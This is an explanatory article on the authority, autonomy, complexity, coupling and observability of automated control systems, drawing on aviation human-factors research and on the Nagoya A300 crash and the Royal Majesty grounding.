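# Authority, Autonomy, Complexity and Coupling in Automated Control Systems

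## What an automated control system is and what its operator does

An automated control system is a machine that senses the state of a process, uses its own rules or model to determine what to do, and acts on the process. Examples include thermostats, ship autopilots, the software that adds servers to a website when traffic rises, and most of the equipment that flies an airliner between take-off and landing. Nearly every such system has an operator, the person who instructs it, watches it and, if necessary, corrects it while it runs.

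Four properties of the system strongly affect what the operator has to know and do: its authority (what it may do, and whether a person can overrule it), its autonomy (how long it acts, and on whose initiative), its complexity (how hard it is to predict) and its coupling (how far a change in one part reaches the others). Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, developed this vocabulary mainly in aviation, after airlines introduced highly automated two-pilot aircraft in the early 1980s.

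### The control loop and the person outside it

A room thermostat shows the basic control loop. A sensor measures the temperature. The thermostat compares the reading with the temperature someone has chosen, and if the room is colder, a switch turns on the heater. The switch is the actuator, the part that acts on the world. The heater warms the room, the reading changes, and the thermostat repeats the comparison. An autopilot that holds altitude works the same way. A pressure sensor gives the altitude, a computer calculates how far that is from the target, and a motor moves the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that pitches the nose up or down. More capable systems use a model instead of a simple rule like the thermostat's. For instance, an airliner's onboard computer works out where to begin the descent by predicting the flight path from the aircraft's weight, the wind and the altitudes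 it must meet further on.

In what engineers call supervisory control, the operator sets goals and monitors the system while the machine does the moment-to-moment controlling. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2000) describes a chain with two computers between the operator and the process. The human-interactive computer takes the operator's instructions and displays what the system is doing. The task-interactive computer reads the sensors and turns the instructions into movements of the actuators. This second computer and the process form an inner loop that runs continuously without human help, while the operator closes a slower outer loop through displays and controls. Pilots once flew by making constant small movements of the stick and throttle, but in a modern transport aircraft they hand over most of that work except during take-off and, usually, landing.

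### The equipment on the flight deck

The autopilot moves the control surfaces so that the aircraft holds or reaches a heading, an altitude, a rate of climb or a path. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991), a NASA memorandum, dates the first automatic aids to before the First World War and their routine use in transport flying to shortly after the Second. Early autopilots did little more than hold heading and altitude.

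The autothrottle sets engine thrust to hold either a given speed or a given level of power. It has to coordinate with the autopilot, because lowering the nose also makes the aircraft go faster.

The flight management system does the planning. Its computer contains a worldwide database of navigation points and approaches. Before departure, the pilots enter the route as a string of waypoints, with any altitudes and speeds they must meet on the way. The computer can then send steering, altitude and speed targets to the autopilot and autothrottle for hours. Pilots read and edit the system's contents on a small screen that shows about twelve lines. For more immediate changes, they use the mode control panel, a strip of knobs and buttons at the top of the instrument panel, where they dial in a heading, altitude or speed and choose how the autopilot will reach it.

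Flight-envelope protection is a feature of fly-by-wire aircraft, in which the pilot's stick sends signals to a computer that moves the control surfaces. The envelope is the range of speeds, attitudes and loads within which the aircraft flies safely, and the protection software prevents the pilot from flying outside it.

Finally, the mode display, a row of short abbreviations on the main screen in front of each pilot, shows the active settings of the autopilot and autothrottle. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) call these indications crude. One pilot told them that "changes can always sneak in unless you stare at it."

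### One altitude change in five roles

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, divided the supervisor's job into five roles: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. All five occur in the following ordinary descent. Suppose an airliner is level at 20,000 feet when a controller clears it to descend to 10,000. The route in its flight management computer still contains an older restriction to cross a waypoint at 12,000 feet, which the crew have forgotten and the controller no longer needs.

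The crew first plan the descent. They can use the flight level change mode, which takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the panel, or the vertical navigation mode, which follows the descent profile in the flight management computer. They choose vertical navigation. They also decide when the descent should start, how fast it should go and where it should end, so that they have criteria to check the machine against.

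Sheridan calls giving the machine its instructions "teaching." For example, a pilot turns the altitude knob to 10,000 feet and presses the button for vertical navigation. Both steps matter. The descent profile in the computer has no effect on the autopilot until someone selects a mode that uses it.

The crew then monitor displays of altitude, speed, active modes and targets, correct small deviations and look for faults. Olson reports that pilots in highly automated cockpits have drifted from scanning all the instruments to checking particular indications to confirm what they expect. So the crew see the descent begin on time and turn to the next radio call. At 12,000 feet the aircraft levels off, not because anything has broken but because a descent in this mode is governed by the higher of two altitudes, the one on the panel or the restriction in the computer.

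To intervene, the pilots have to notice the problem, work out its cause and find a remedy. They can delete the old restriction, switch to flight level change mode, or disconnect the autopilot and descend by hand. However, they cannot always fly by hand. Olson points out that an automatic approach in very poor visibility demands more than a human pilot can do. In that case, the crew can correct the machine only by giving it further instructions.

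If all goes well, the pilots learn from the episode that the higher altitude governs, but they may equally conclude that the autopilot is unreliable. A wrong lesson like this stays in their mental model, their working picture of how the machine behaves, and leads them to plan the next descent badly.

### Modes

A mode is a setting of the machine that determines how it interprets inputs and which goals it pursues. Modes let a few knobs serve many purposes, but the same action can have quite different results in different modes. In January 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed several miles short of the runway at Strasbourg. In Olson's account, the crew meant to set a descent angle of about three degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode that interpreted the entry as a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute.

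Human factors researchers call this a mode error, in which the operator does what would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. Woods and Sarter insist that the error requires both an operator who has lost track of the mode and a device that responds differently to the same input in different modes, and they reject the habit of attributing it to only one of them. Operators can easily lose track because many mode changes are indirect, meaning that the software switches modes by itself, based on earlier pilot inputs, its own logic and the conditions it senses.

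The result is often an automation surprise, in which the machine does something its operator did not expect or fails to do something expected. From their studies of airline crews, Woods and Sarter conclude that the risk is greatest when the machine acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the pilots' understanding of it has gaps, and it gives weak feedback. They also found that crews generally discovered their misunderstanding from the aircraft's odd behaviour, such as flying through an altitude at which it should have levelled off, rather than from the displays. By then there may be little time left to recover.

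### Why more automation makes the operator matter more

In 1983 the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published a paper called "Ironies of Automation". Her first irony, as *The ironies of human factors* (2025) summarises it, was that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution becomes. The machine takes over the routine work, and the operator must judge whether it is working correctly and step in when it is not. Unskilled operators can do neither because they do not know what to look for. Automation also removes the practice that builds this skill. People retrieve knowledge efficiently when they use it often, and they learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing what happens.

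Later evidence from the cockpit mostly fits her argument. Olson writes that as pilots became supervisors, they took wrong control actions less often but more often failed to act when action was necessary. He also describes a simulator study of a system that automatically loaded controllers' clearances into the aircraft's computers. One clearance was to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft's current one. Pilots with the automatic system were less likely to catch the mistake. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, they responded late or in the wrong way because they had a poor grasp of their current altitude, and some began troubleshooting the autopilot even though it was working correctly.

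Automation does not always reduce the operator's awareness, and much depends on how the particular system is designed. Studies of failure detection on autopilot-flown approaches, which Olson also reviews, suggest that automation can improve performance where it lowers workload without removing the feedback pilots rely on. Other research found that when automation freed pilots from the details of control, they could have a better picture of the whole route. These findings do not contradict Bainbridge's claim, which concerns how much depends on the operator, and her argument calls for a well-informed operator with time to think.

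The difficulty remains. Pritchett told the Volpe Center, a US government transport research centre, that as the technology advances "human tasks are becoming rare and more difficult". Barshi, writing about automation surprises across several kinds of transport, singles out the timely move from supervising ("on the loop") to controlling ("in the loop").

### Where the list of properties comes from

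By 1991 there was no sign in the safety record that automation had made flying more dangerous. Billings noted that accident rates had held steady or fallen for two decades, and that ground-proximity warnings had sharply reduced the number of crews who flew a sound aircraft into terrain. But he worried about a new class of accident that seemed to be caused by the interaction between crew and automation. In that memorandum he listed eleven attributes that good automation should have, including accountability, subordination, predictability and error tolerance. These attributes are aims for designers and do not identify which features of existing machines cause the trouble.

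That second kind of list appears in a later NASA memorandum with an almost identical title, *Human-Centered Aviation Automation*. In it, Billings (1996) relates many incidents and a few serious accidents to complexity, autonomy, coupling, and "opacity, or inadequate feedback to operators". The publisher's description of Billings's 1997 book lists the same four factors. Norman (1989) had already raised the concern about feedback in *The "Problem" of Automation*, where he blamed inappropriate feedback and interaction and denied that there was too much automation as such.

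Authority is missing from both of these lists, although the 1991 aim of subordination covers some of the same ground. The term comes from another group, led by David Woods at Ohio State University. In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) devote a section to what they call responsibility-authority double binds, in which people answer for an outcome but lack the power to determine it. In 1998, Woods and Sarter wrote of machines' growing "autonomy, authority and complexity" and treated coupling as something that builds up when modes multiply and interact.

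Olson's 2000 report includes the full set of authority, autonomy, complexity, coupling and low observability. Olson, a US Air Force major, wrote it at the Air Command and Staff College as a synthesis of other people's research. He credits the list to "Automation Surprises", a 1997 handbook chapter by Nadine Sarter, with whom he had published in 1998, Woods and Billings. He takes the separate definitions from earlier works. Those of authority, complexity, coupling and observability come from *Behind Human Error*, and that of autonomy comes from a 1996 chapter on "decomposing automation" by Woods alone. No single person invented the list. It formed from two overlapping lists, one from NASA and one from Ohio State, which merged in the mid-1990s, when Billings, Woods and Sarter were writing together.

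The wording differs somewhat from author to author. These definitions keep what the versions have in common, and where the authors stress different things they take in both:

- Authority is the scope of action that a machine has, including any power to block or overrule a person's input. Olson's definition is narrower and covers only the blocking and overruling.
- Autonomy is the capacity to act for long periods, or to start actions, without an immediately preceding human instruction. Olson stresses the long periods. Billings, as the blog article *Pitfalls of Automation* (2011) relays him, stresses activity that the machine initiates.
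- Complexity is the number of parts, modes and conditions that together determine what the machine does, and so how hard it is to predict.
- Coupling is the set of links through which a change in one part of a system changes others, and how little time or slack those links leave.
- Observability is how easily an operator can tell what the machine is doing, why, and what it will do next.

Woods and Sarter define observability as the mental work needed to extract meaning from the available data. Unlike the other four properties, it therefore depends on the person looking and their situation as well as on the machine. Two aircraft with identical autopilots have the same authority, autonomy, complexity and coupling, but they differ in observability if one draws the planned descent as a picture and the other shows only the abbreviations of the active modes. Even when a figure is available in the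 flight management computer, a busy pilot who does not know that it matters, or which page it is on, will not observe it.

Olson argues that designers can improve a poor display by applying known principles of human factors, whereas a system must often be complex, coupled and autonomous to do its job at all. He is less settled about authority. In one chapter he groups it with the properties that design can do little to limit, but in the next he names authority and feedback as the places where designers should concentrate their effort.

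## Authority and the power to overrule

Writers on automation use "authority" for three different things, and whether designers can do much about a machine's authority depends on which one is meant. Engineers often mean the scope of action that someone has delegated to the machine: which parts of the process it can move, how far, how fast and in what circumstances. Olson uses it only for the power to block or override a person's input. Regulators are more concerned with the formal right to decide, which on an airliner belongs to the captain. The FAA's *Automation*, a 2003 chapter of design rules from the US aviation regulator, requires designers to keep the user in command because the user is ultimately responsible for the task and automation can fail.

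The autopilot and the flight-envelope protection on a fly-by-wire airliner have authority in different senses. The autopilot steers the aircraft for hours in cruise, but a pilot can switch it off with a button on the stick. Flight-envelope protection has no effect on most flights, but if a pilot pulls back far enough to stall the aircraft, the software stops the nose from rising any further, however hard the pilot pulls. The autopilot therefore has much wider scope, but only the protection software can overrule the pilot. The captain has the formal right to decide in both cases, but has no means of exercising it against the protection software.

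The definition of authority given earlier leaves out the formal right, which stays with a person however the equipment works.

### Who hands the authority over

Sometimes the operator delegates authority to the computer. A pilot who presses the vertical navigation button gives the computer control of the descent while that mode is on, and can take control back by choosing another mode or disconnecting the autopilot.

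Designers also delegate authority to the automation, years before the flight, and the pilot often cannot revoke it. Olson gives two reasons. One is to prevent unsafe operation, for example with software that keeps the aircraft from flying too fast or too slowly. The other is to stop people from interfering with the automation while it works. His example is trim, the adjustment that holds the nose at a given angle without steady pressure on the controls. Some autopilots disable the pilot's trim switch while they are on.

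Operators normally know what authority they have delegated to a machine but may not know what its designers have delegated. On the 737 MAX, two of which crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, Boeing gave software the power to move the tailplane without describing the software in the pilots' manuals. The two kinds of delegation also mix when pilots select a mode, because they grant the machine the authority they intend to, along with any other authority the designers attached to that mode.

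### Hard limits and soft limits

A hard limit is one that a pilot cannot exceed with any control input. Airbus builds such limits into its fly-by-wire aircraft. If the pilot of an A320 with all its systems working holds the stick fully to one side, the aircraft will bank no further than about 67 degrees. If the pilot holds the stick fully back, the wings will carry no more than about two and a half times their load in level flight.

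A soft limit resists an operator's command, but the operator can override it. When a pilot rolls a Boeing 777 past about 35 degrees of bank, the control wheel pushes back, and if the pilot lets go, the aircraft returns to a shallower bank. The pilot can keep rolling by pushing hard enough to overcome the wheel's resistance.

The case for hard limits is that they let a pilot get the most out of the aircraft in an emergency with one crude movement. If an A320 crew suddenly sees a hillside ahead, the pilot can pull the stick fully back at once, and the software will hold the wings just short of a stall. Without that protection, the pilot has perhaps two seconds to find by feel how hard to pull to clear the hill without stalling. This argument fits an exception in the FAA's rules, which advise against automation that can veto the user's actions with no means of override, except where the user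 does not have enough time to decide.

The argument for soft limits is that pilots sometimes have a legitimate reason to override the machine. Olson accepts that good design can make these occasions rarer, but he argues that designers cannot foresee all of them. For instance, a load limit protects the aircraft's structure, but a pilot about to hit the ground would willingly damage the structure to avoid a crash. Olson describes a China Airlines Boeing 747 that lost an engine off San Francisco and fell 30,000 feet before the crew recovered it, with structural damage. Supporters of soft limits can argue that a crew in such a dive must be free to overstress the aircraft, to which supporters of hard limits can reply that protection software might have stopped the loss of control before it became a dive.

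Much of the disagreement is about whether it is more dangerous for pilots to exceed a limit by mistake or to be unable to exceed it when they have a good reason. Accident records are of little help, because they seldom include stalls that software prevented. Hard limits make false sensor readings more dangerous, because a pilot who knows that a reading is wrong can override a soft limit but not a hard one. Airbus reduces this risk by withdrawing some protections when the computers detect faulty inputs, but the risk remains when they fail to detect a fault.

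### Losing the power to overrule without a lockout

Hard limits and disabled switches are physical lockouts, the most obvious way a machine restricts a person's authority. Olson describes two other ways, in which the pilot remains physically free to overrule the machine.

One problem arises when checking the machine's answer takes more effort than a person can manage. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, studied computer aids that help crews change their route in flight. They argue that these tools can be brittle, meaning that they can fail in situations their designers did not anticipate, because their model of the world is often incomplete. Thirty pilots used an experimental system, the Flight Planning Testbed, which could suggest flight plans. According to Olson, pilots often followed risky suggestions when the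 system had failed to account for where hazardous weather was heading.

*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes the same experiment repeated with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. The researchers wanted to know when a computer's suggestions influence people's planning, for better or worse, and how those suggestions change their thinking.

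The planning aid could not operate the controls, and the pilots were free to reject its plans. Olson argues that it still usurped their authority because its calculations were too complex for them to judge whether the answer was sound. His reading is plausible, but while some pilots may have accepted a bad plan because they could not check it, others may have seen no need to. Only the first group lost any authority, and a clearer display of the aid's assumptions would help them more than it would help the second.

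The other restriction is time. A pilot may know exactly what the machine should do instead and still have to find the right page on a small screen, type in the change and confirm it while the aircraft flies on. Olson cites research he and Sarter published in 1998 on pilots of computerised cockpits, in which over 75% of the problems pilots reported with overriding automation concerned reprogramming it rather than taking manual control.

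Olson does not give the number of reports behind this figure. It is a share of the problems pilots mentioned, so it does not show how often attempts to override fail or how dangerous the failures are. One lockout close to the ground could matter more than many slow edits in cruise. But the figure suggests that an easily reached disconnect button addresses the smaller part of the problem. A pilot who needs to reprogram the automation usually wants it to keep flying the aircraft in a different way, and disconnecting it means the pilot has to fly by hand while replanning.

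### Asking first or acting unless stopped

Designers also choose when the pilot can refuse an action. Under management by consent, the machine takes no action until the pilot explicitly agrees. The alternative is management by exception, in which the machine can start actions on its own and the pilot has to stop the unwanted ones.

In *Automation management strategies: pilot preferences and operational experiences*, 206 airline pilots answered survey questions about these two arrangements and full automation. They strongly preferred consent, most often citing control as the reason, but their preference shifted towards exception when time was short, workload was high, or the task was not critical. Automation had surprised 78.2% of them at some point.

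These preferences do not show that consent works. Consent is useful only to the extent that pilots can see what is wrong with a proposal. Olson and Sarter (2001) tested this ability in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*. They asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents in which the machine's proposed goals and actions could conflict with what the situation required, and studied how the type of conflict, time pressure and display design affected this ability.

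Olson's account of his closely related doctoral research shows how consent can fail. Time pressure made pilots significantly less able to notice that the automation was carrying out a controller's clearance wrongly. Pilots also often missed cases in which the automation did more than they expected. To detect one error, they needed information on a particular computer page. Nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened that page still missed the error among cluttered rows of similar numbers.

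Pilots thus want the machine to act first when time is short, which is also when they are worst at catching its mistakes. Switching back to consent would not solve this, because under the same pressure they may approve a proposal without really checking it. Consent helps most when the pilot has time to examine the proposal and the display shows everything the machine is about to change.

### Nagoya, 26 April 1994

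A China Airlines Airbus A300 crashed while trying to land at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. Olson writes that the autopilot's design did not allow the pilots to override it by pushing against it. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's official *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) found instead that the pilots could override part of what the autopilot was doing, and that doing so made the situation worse.

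The A300 controls pitch with its elevators and its horizontal stabilizer, a much larger surface that pivots to trim the aircraft. The elevators sit at the back of the stabilizer. The whole assembly has about three times the area of the elevators, so moving the stabilizer one degree has considerably more effect than moving the elevators one degree.

The copilot was flying the approach by hand. At about 1,070 feet, he accidentally triggered the go lever, which commands a go-around, in which the crew abandons the landing and climbs away. The lever is just below the thrust lever's knob and operates in the same direction that fingers move when gripping the knob. Thrust increased and the aircraft levelled off above the proper descent path. The flight director, which computes the guidance that the autopilot follows, changed to go-around mode. The captain saw what had happened and told the copilot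 to disengage it.

Thirteen seconds after the copilot touched the lever, someone switched on both autopilots. The Commission could not establish which pilot did so, but it thinks the crew may have wanted help returning to the descent path. Because the flight director was still in go-around mode, the autopilots adopted that mode and acted to raise the nose. Meanwhile, the copilot was pushing the control wheel forward to get down to the runway, and the captain told him to keep pushing.

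The pilot's force on the control wheel overrode the autopilots' control of the elevators. The designers had provided this override so that a crew could regain control from a malfunctioning autopilot, but it did not extend to the stabilizer, which stayed under autopilot control. In about 18 seconds the stabilizer moved from 5.3 degrees nose-up to 12.3 degrees, close to its limit. At first the elevators cancelled out its effect and the aircraft began to descend, so the pilots had little sign of the conflict apart from a very heavy control wheel.

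The copilot pressed his trim switch three times, probably to relieve that force, but the switch does not work while an autopilot is on. The captain pointed out twice more that the aircraft was in go-around mode. To leave that mode, the crew had to select other modes for both the vertical and horizontal paths. They could not go directly to landing mode, which the Commission infers they tried to do.

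Forty-four seconds after the lever was triggered, the copilot disconnected the autopilots. The crew now had full control in principle, but the stabilizer stayed where the autopilots had left it, and the copilot told the captain that he still could not push the nose down. Eight seconds later, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air passed 11.5 degrees, and automatic stall protection increased the thrust, which pushed the nose up further.

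The captain took over and held the wheel fully forward, but the aircraft climbed. He reduced thrust, then gave up the landing and increased thrust again. The trim switch now worked, but he used it only in short bursts, apparently unaware of the stabilizer's position. The nose rose to more than 52 degrees and the aircraft stalled. It hit the ground 100 seconds after the copilot had touched the lever.

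The crew thus ran into a lockout at the trim switch and a reprogramming problem in the mode change. A pilot could still have disconnected the autopilots at any time during the 31 seconds they were on, and then trimmed the stabilizer back. To do so, however, the pilots had to realise that the autopilots were moving the stabilizer against them, and the cockpit had no warning to alert them. Airbus had originally designed an audible warning of stabilizer movement for both manual and automatic flight. When the British regulator asked for less of this noise during automatic landings, Airbus removed the warning from all autopilot flight.

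Airbus also knew about the conflict. In 1985, 1989 and 1991, crews had worked against the automation and left the aircraft badly mistrimmed. In June 1993 the company offered a modification that would disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode, above 400 feet, whenever a pilot applied more than 15 kilograms of force to the wheel. Airbus classed the modification as "recommended", and China Airlines decided to install it when the flight control computers next needed repair. None of the computers went for repair before the crash. The Commission concluded that the modification would have prevented the abnormal trim, and it listed Airbus's failure to make it mandatory among twelve causal factors. The list also includes the crew's poor understanding of the automation and inadequate coordination, so the division of authority was only part of the cause.

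Authorities in France, the United States, Japan and Taiwan ordered operators to install the modification within months of the accident. With it, a pilot who pushes hard enough above 400 feet regains control of the whole aircraft instead of the elevators alone. Below that height the old conflict could still occur, and the US National Transportation Safety Board recommended a disconnect that would work at any altitude and in any mode.

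### Finding the conflict beforehand

Olson argues that pilots who cannot overrule a machine after it has acted have to anticipate the conflict before it occurs. His point also applies to machines that pilots can switch off, as at Nagoya, because a pilot who disconnects an autopilot inherits whatever it has already done to the aircraft. Before handing over control, pilots therefore need to know which switches will stop working, what will happen if they push against the machine, how to leave the mode, and what condition the aircraft will be in afterwards. They have to learn most of this on the ground.

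Olson also thinks that no pilot can do it for every situation, because the machines are so complex and conditions change so quickly. The captain is still responsible for the result, which creates the double bind that Woods and colleagues describe.

Airbus and China Airlines had tried to prepare crews for this conflict. The A300 manual warned pilots not to override the autopilot in go-around mode. But it also described the override as protection against abnormal autopilot behavior, and gave no criteria for when to use it. After the 1991 incident, Airbus added a demonstration of autopilot misuse during a go-around to simulator training. The copilot's instructor marked that item as complete in 1992, but the Commission could not find out how he had taught it. The captain trained on a different simulator, with an older checklist that did not include the item.

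The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission recommended that China Airlines give its crews more training in rarely used mode changes and manual overrides. It did not expect training to be enough, because people under high stress can reason through less in the little time they have. It also asked the French authorities to review the design with Airbus, taking into account how crews think and behave in an emergency. This shifts some of the work of anticipating conflicts from pilots to designers, who have more time but, as Olson points out, cannot foresee every situation either.

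## Autonomy and action without instruction

Autonomy describes how long a machine keeps acting after its last instruction and whether it starts actions that nobody has just asked for. The word has other senses too, and a machine that is highly autonomous in one may have little autonomy in another.

### What people mean by "autonomous"

People often call a machine autonomous if it runs for a long time without input. An officer can set a ship's autopilot to a compass heading, and it will hold that heading for a day or more with small movements of the rudder. These movements all carry out the officer's single instruction, and the autopilot never initiates a change of heading.

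A machine can also be autonomous in the sense that it starts an action without an immediately preceding instruction. At Nagoya, the stall protection increased the A300's thrust without a request from either pilot. The qualifier "immediately preceding" is necessary because every automatic action results from some earlier instruction by an operator, installer or designer. A thermostat that starts the heater at three in the morning is using a temperature that somebody set weeks ago. It matters to operators whether they can still connect the action with something they did.

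*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) divides autonomy differently, into self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to take care of itself, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers were more self-sufficient than self-directed. They could have done more on their own, but a mistake would have had such serious consequences that a large team of engineers managed them in detail. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite error is over-trust, letting a machine act freely in a situation beyond its abilities.

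A home thermostat has plenty of both qualities as long as its job stays narrow, but it would work poorly as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. Self-sufficiency therefore depends on the situation as well as the machine.

A machine can run unattended for long only if it is self-sufficient enough to cope with whatever comes up. Self-directedness has more to do with permission. NASA could have made its rovers more self-directed by changing a policy, without modifying the rovers. To that extent, self-directedness is a matter of authority. The definition of autonomy given earlier covers only running for a long time and acting without being prompted.

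### Autonomy without authority, and authority without autonomy

A machine can have a lot of autonomy and almost no authority. Many ships, for example, have a depth alarm that compares the water under the keel with a limit the crew has set. The alarm can run for a whole voyage without anyone touching it, but it is not a full control system because it can only warn the crew and does not act on the ship. The officer on watch may silence it and sail on.

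The A320's hard limit on bank angle is the opposite case. It may act for only a few seconds, but the pilot cannot override it while it does.

Authority and autonomy call for different remedies. Operators in conflict with a machine that has too much authority need a way to overrule it. If the machine has simply been running for a long time, they may already have an override but lack a reason to use it.

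### Neglect time and fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it keeps performing acceptably after its operator stops attending to it. The interaction time is how long the operator must then spend getting the robot ready to be left alone again.

These two times determine how many robots one person can look after, a number that Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, call the fan-out. Each robot goes through a repeating cycle made up of one interaction and one period of neglect. The share of the operator's attention that it needs is the interaction time divided by the length of the whole cycle. If each robot takes one fifth of the operator's attention, the operator can manage five. In general:

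fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a robot can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention. The fan-out, or the number of such robots one operator can handle, is 60/15 + 1 = 5. After attending to the first robot, the operator spends 15 seconds on each of the other four. Those four take 60 seconds in total, so the first robot needs attention again just as the operator gets back to it.

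This schedule leaves the operator no spare time. It also requires the operator to move from one robot to the next instantly, although people usually need a moment to work out what a machine has been doing. If this takes five seconds each time, each robot in a group of four would go unattended for 65 seconds, which is too long, so the operator can manage only three.

The calculation also assumes that the robots are alike, do unrelated jobs and need help one at a time. If two get stuck at the same time, one has to wait. The calculation treats neglect time as constant, although a robot that can cross an empty floor for minutes without help may need it every few seconds in a crowd. If the crowd surrounds all five robots, their neglect times shrink together. The calculation also assumes that the operator has no other duties and never gets tired. The formula is therefore best read as an upper limit,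 and the same would be true for a person who supervises several long-running software agents.

Neglect time depends on more than the robot. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) treats interface design and robot autonomy as factors that determine how well an operator can use the time a robot leaves free. A clearer display can shorten each interaction and so raise fan-out without changing the robot.

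Neglect time also does not measure initiative. A robot that repeats one movement for an hour scores higher than one that picks its own tasks but needs help every ten minutes. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (Pittman, 2024) describes an alternative by Meakin, which is roughly the share of a system's changes that happen without a supervisor's involvement. If a supervisor stepped in for 20 changes out of 100, the share is 80%. Pittman objects that the existing measures work only for people who know the system's goals and design, usually during development or testing. Neglect time has a similar limitation, because somebody has to know what performance is acceptable and notice when the system falls short of it.

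### How the operator's job changes

A helmsman who turns the wheel sees the bow swing within seconds, but an officer who programs a turning point into an autopilot may not see the result until the next day. If the ship then turns the wrong way, the officer has to remember an entry made many hours earlier, among dozens of others. The crew in the descent example had the same problem with the altitude restriction they had forgotten.

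The person on duty may not have made the entry. Ships' officers, and pilots on the longest flights, relieve one another every few hours and take over settings that someone else chose. The equipment may show the setting, but it seldom shows why someone chose it or whether they meant it to be temporary.

Long periods of automatic operation also change what operators perceive. Lee and Seppelt's *Human Factors in Automation Design* gives the example of a driver who feels forces on the wheel while steering, but who may be left with only the view of the road when a system keeps the car in its lane. In paper mills, automation moved operators from the plant floor to control rooms, away from the vibrations, sounds and smells that many of them had relied on. People who only monitor are also more likely to attend to other things, so they get even less feedback.

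Operators cannot examine every instrument for hours, so they come to check mainly for the events they expect, as the crew in the descent example did. This is a sensible use of limited attention, and it helps them notice when a machine misses its next action. They are less likely to notice an action that nobody expected, and they can be misled if another event resembles the expected one.

### Indirect mode changes

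Some unexpected actions are changes in the machine's own mode. Suppose a pilot sets the autopilot to descend to 10,000 feet at 1,500 feet per minute. Shortly before 10,000 feet, the autopilot switches without further instruction from the mode that holds the rate of descent to one that gradually levels the aircraft off, and then to a third that holds the altitude.

These automatic switches are indirect mode changes, and pilots have good reason to want many of them. Without the ones in this example, someone would have to press a button at the right moment to stop the descent.

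Pilots can lose track of the mode when the machine changes it at a time they did not expect, or when they did not know it could make the change. A pilot may then be wrong about the current mode without having misread a setting, because the earlier reading was accurate when it was made. Checking for expected events does not help much, since at first the only sign of the change may be a new abbreviation on the mode display.

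Sarter and Woods studied these surprises on the Airbus A320. In 1997, they published experiences reported by its pilots. They followed this with a full-mission simulation, in which crews fly a complete trip in a simulator. In *Team play with a powerful and independent agent* (2000), they define mode awareness as knowing and understanding what the automation is doing and will do next. They deny that a lack of it is simply a problem with pilots.

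In their 1998 review of their own and related research, Woods and Sarter describe the evidence as a funnel. Simulator studies reveal various problems in how crews and automation interact. The same problems occur occasionally in airline service, mostly without significant consequences, but a small number contribute to near misses or accidents. That number is small partly because pilots compensate for the equipment by developing workarounds, warning one another about particular features and avoiding some functions.

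### The Royal Majesty, 9 and 10 June 1995

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at midday on 9 June with 1,509 people on board. Soon after departure, the navigator set the autopilot to follow a programmed track and correct for wind and current using positions from a GPS receiver. The next evening the ship ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island, 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

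The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the accident to 12:52 on the first day, when the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, speed and compass heading. Except for a few minutes shortly after 13:00, it stayed in that mode for the rest of the voyage. The switch was an indirect mode change because it resulted from the receiver's setup and a condition it sensed, and no officer requested it at the time.

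Dead reckoning did not correct for the wind and sea that were pushing the ship west-southwest. The autopilot was not programmed to detect the change and went on steering by the estimated positions. The map display therefore showed the ship on its track while the ship drifted further from it.

The receiver gave a one-second series of chirps and showed "DR" and "SOL" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the main console. It had a connection for a louder external alarm, but the installer had not used it. The officers relied instead on an alarm in the autopilot, which compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own dead-reckoning estimate and sounded if they differed by more than 200 metres. Earlier trouble with the antenna had usually set this alarm off, so they probably took its silence to mean that the GPS was working. But both devices were now doing dead reckoning from the same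 compass and speed readings, so their positions agreed and the alarm stayed silent.

The watch changed every four hours, or eight times between the failure and the grounding. The officers plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, as the captain required, but they took it from the GPS receiver, so the plotting could not reveal that the receiver was wrong. The ship also had Loran-C, a navigation system that uses radio stations on land, which gave the correct position where the ship grounded. Two officers said they had compared the two systems from time to time, but the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking them.

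The depth alarm also kept its setting from one watch to the next. The crew normally set it to sound at less than three metres under the keel, but in port they set it to zero so that it would not sound continuously. After the accident, investigators found it set to zero. At its usual setting, it might have warned the officer on watch as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

On the second evening, the chief officer expected to pass the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. At about 18:45, a target appeared on the radar at the expected time, bearing and distance. He could not see it because of the glare from the setting sun, but he told the captain that the ship had passed the buoy. The target was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles away. The second officer, who had the next watch, did not see the next buoy but told the captain that he had, because the GPS showed the ship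 on track and he thought the radar might have missed the buoy.

Lookouts reported red lights high above the water, which turned out to be on Nantucket, and then blue and white water straight ahead. The second officer acknowledged both reports but did nothing. At about 22:20 the ship swerved unexpectedly, and he switched to manual steering at once. The captain ran to the bridge, saw Nantucket on the radar and ordered a hard turn to the right. The ship struck the shoal before the helmsman could respond.

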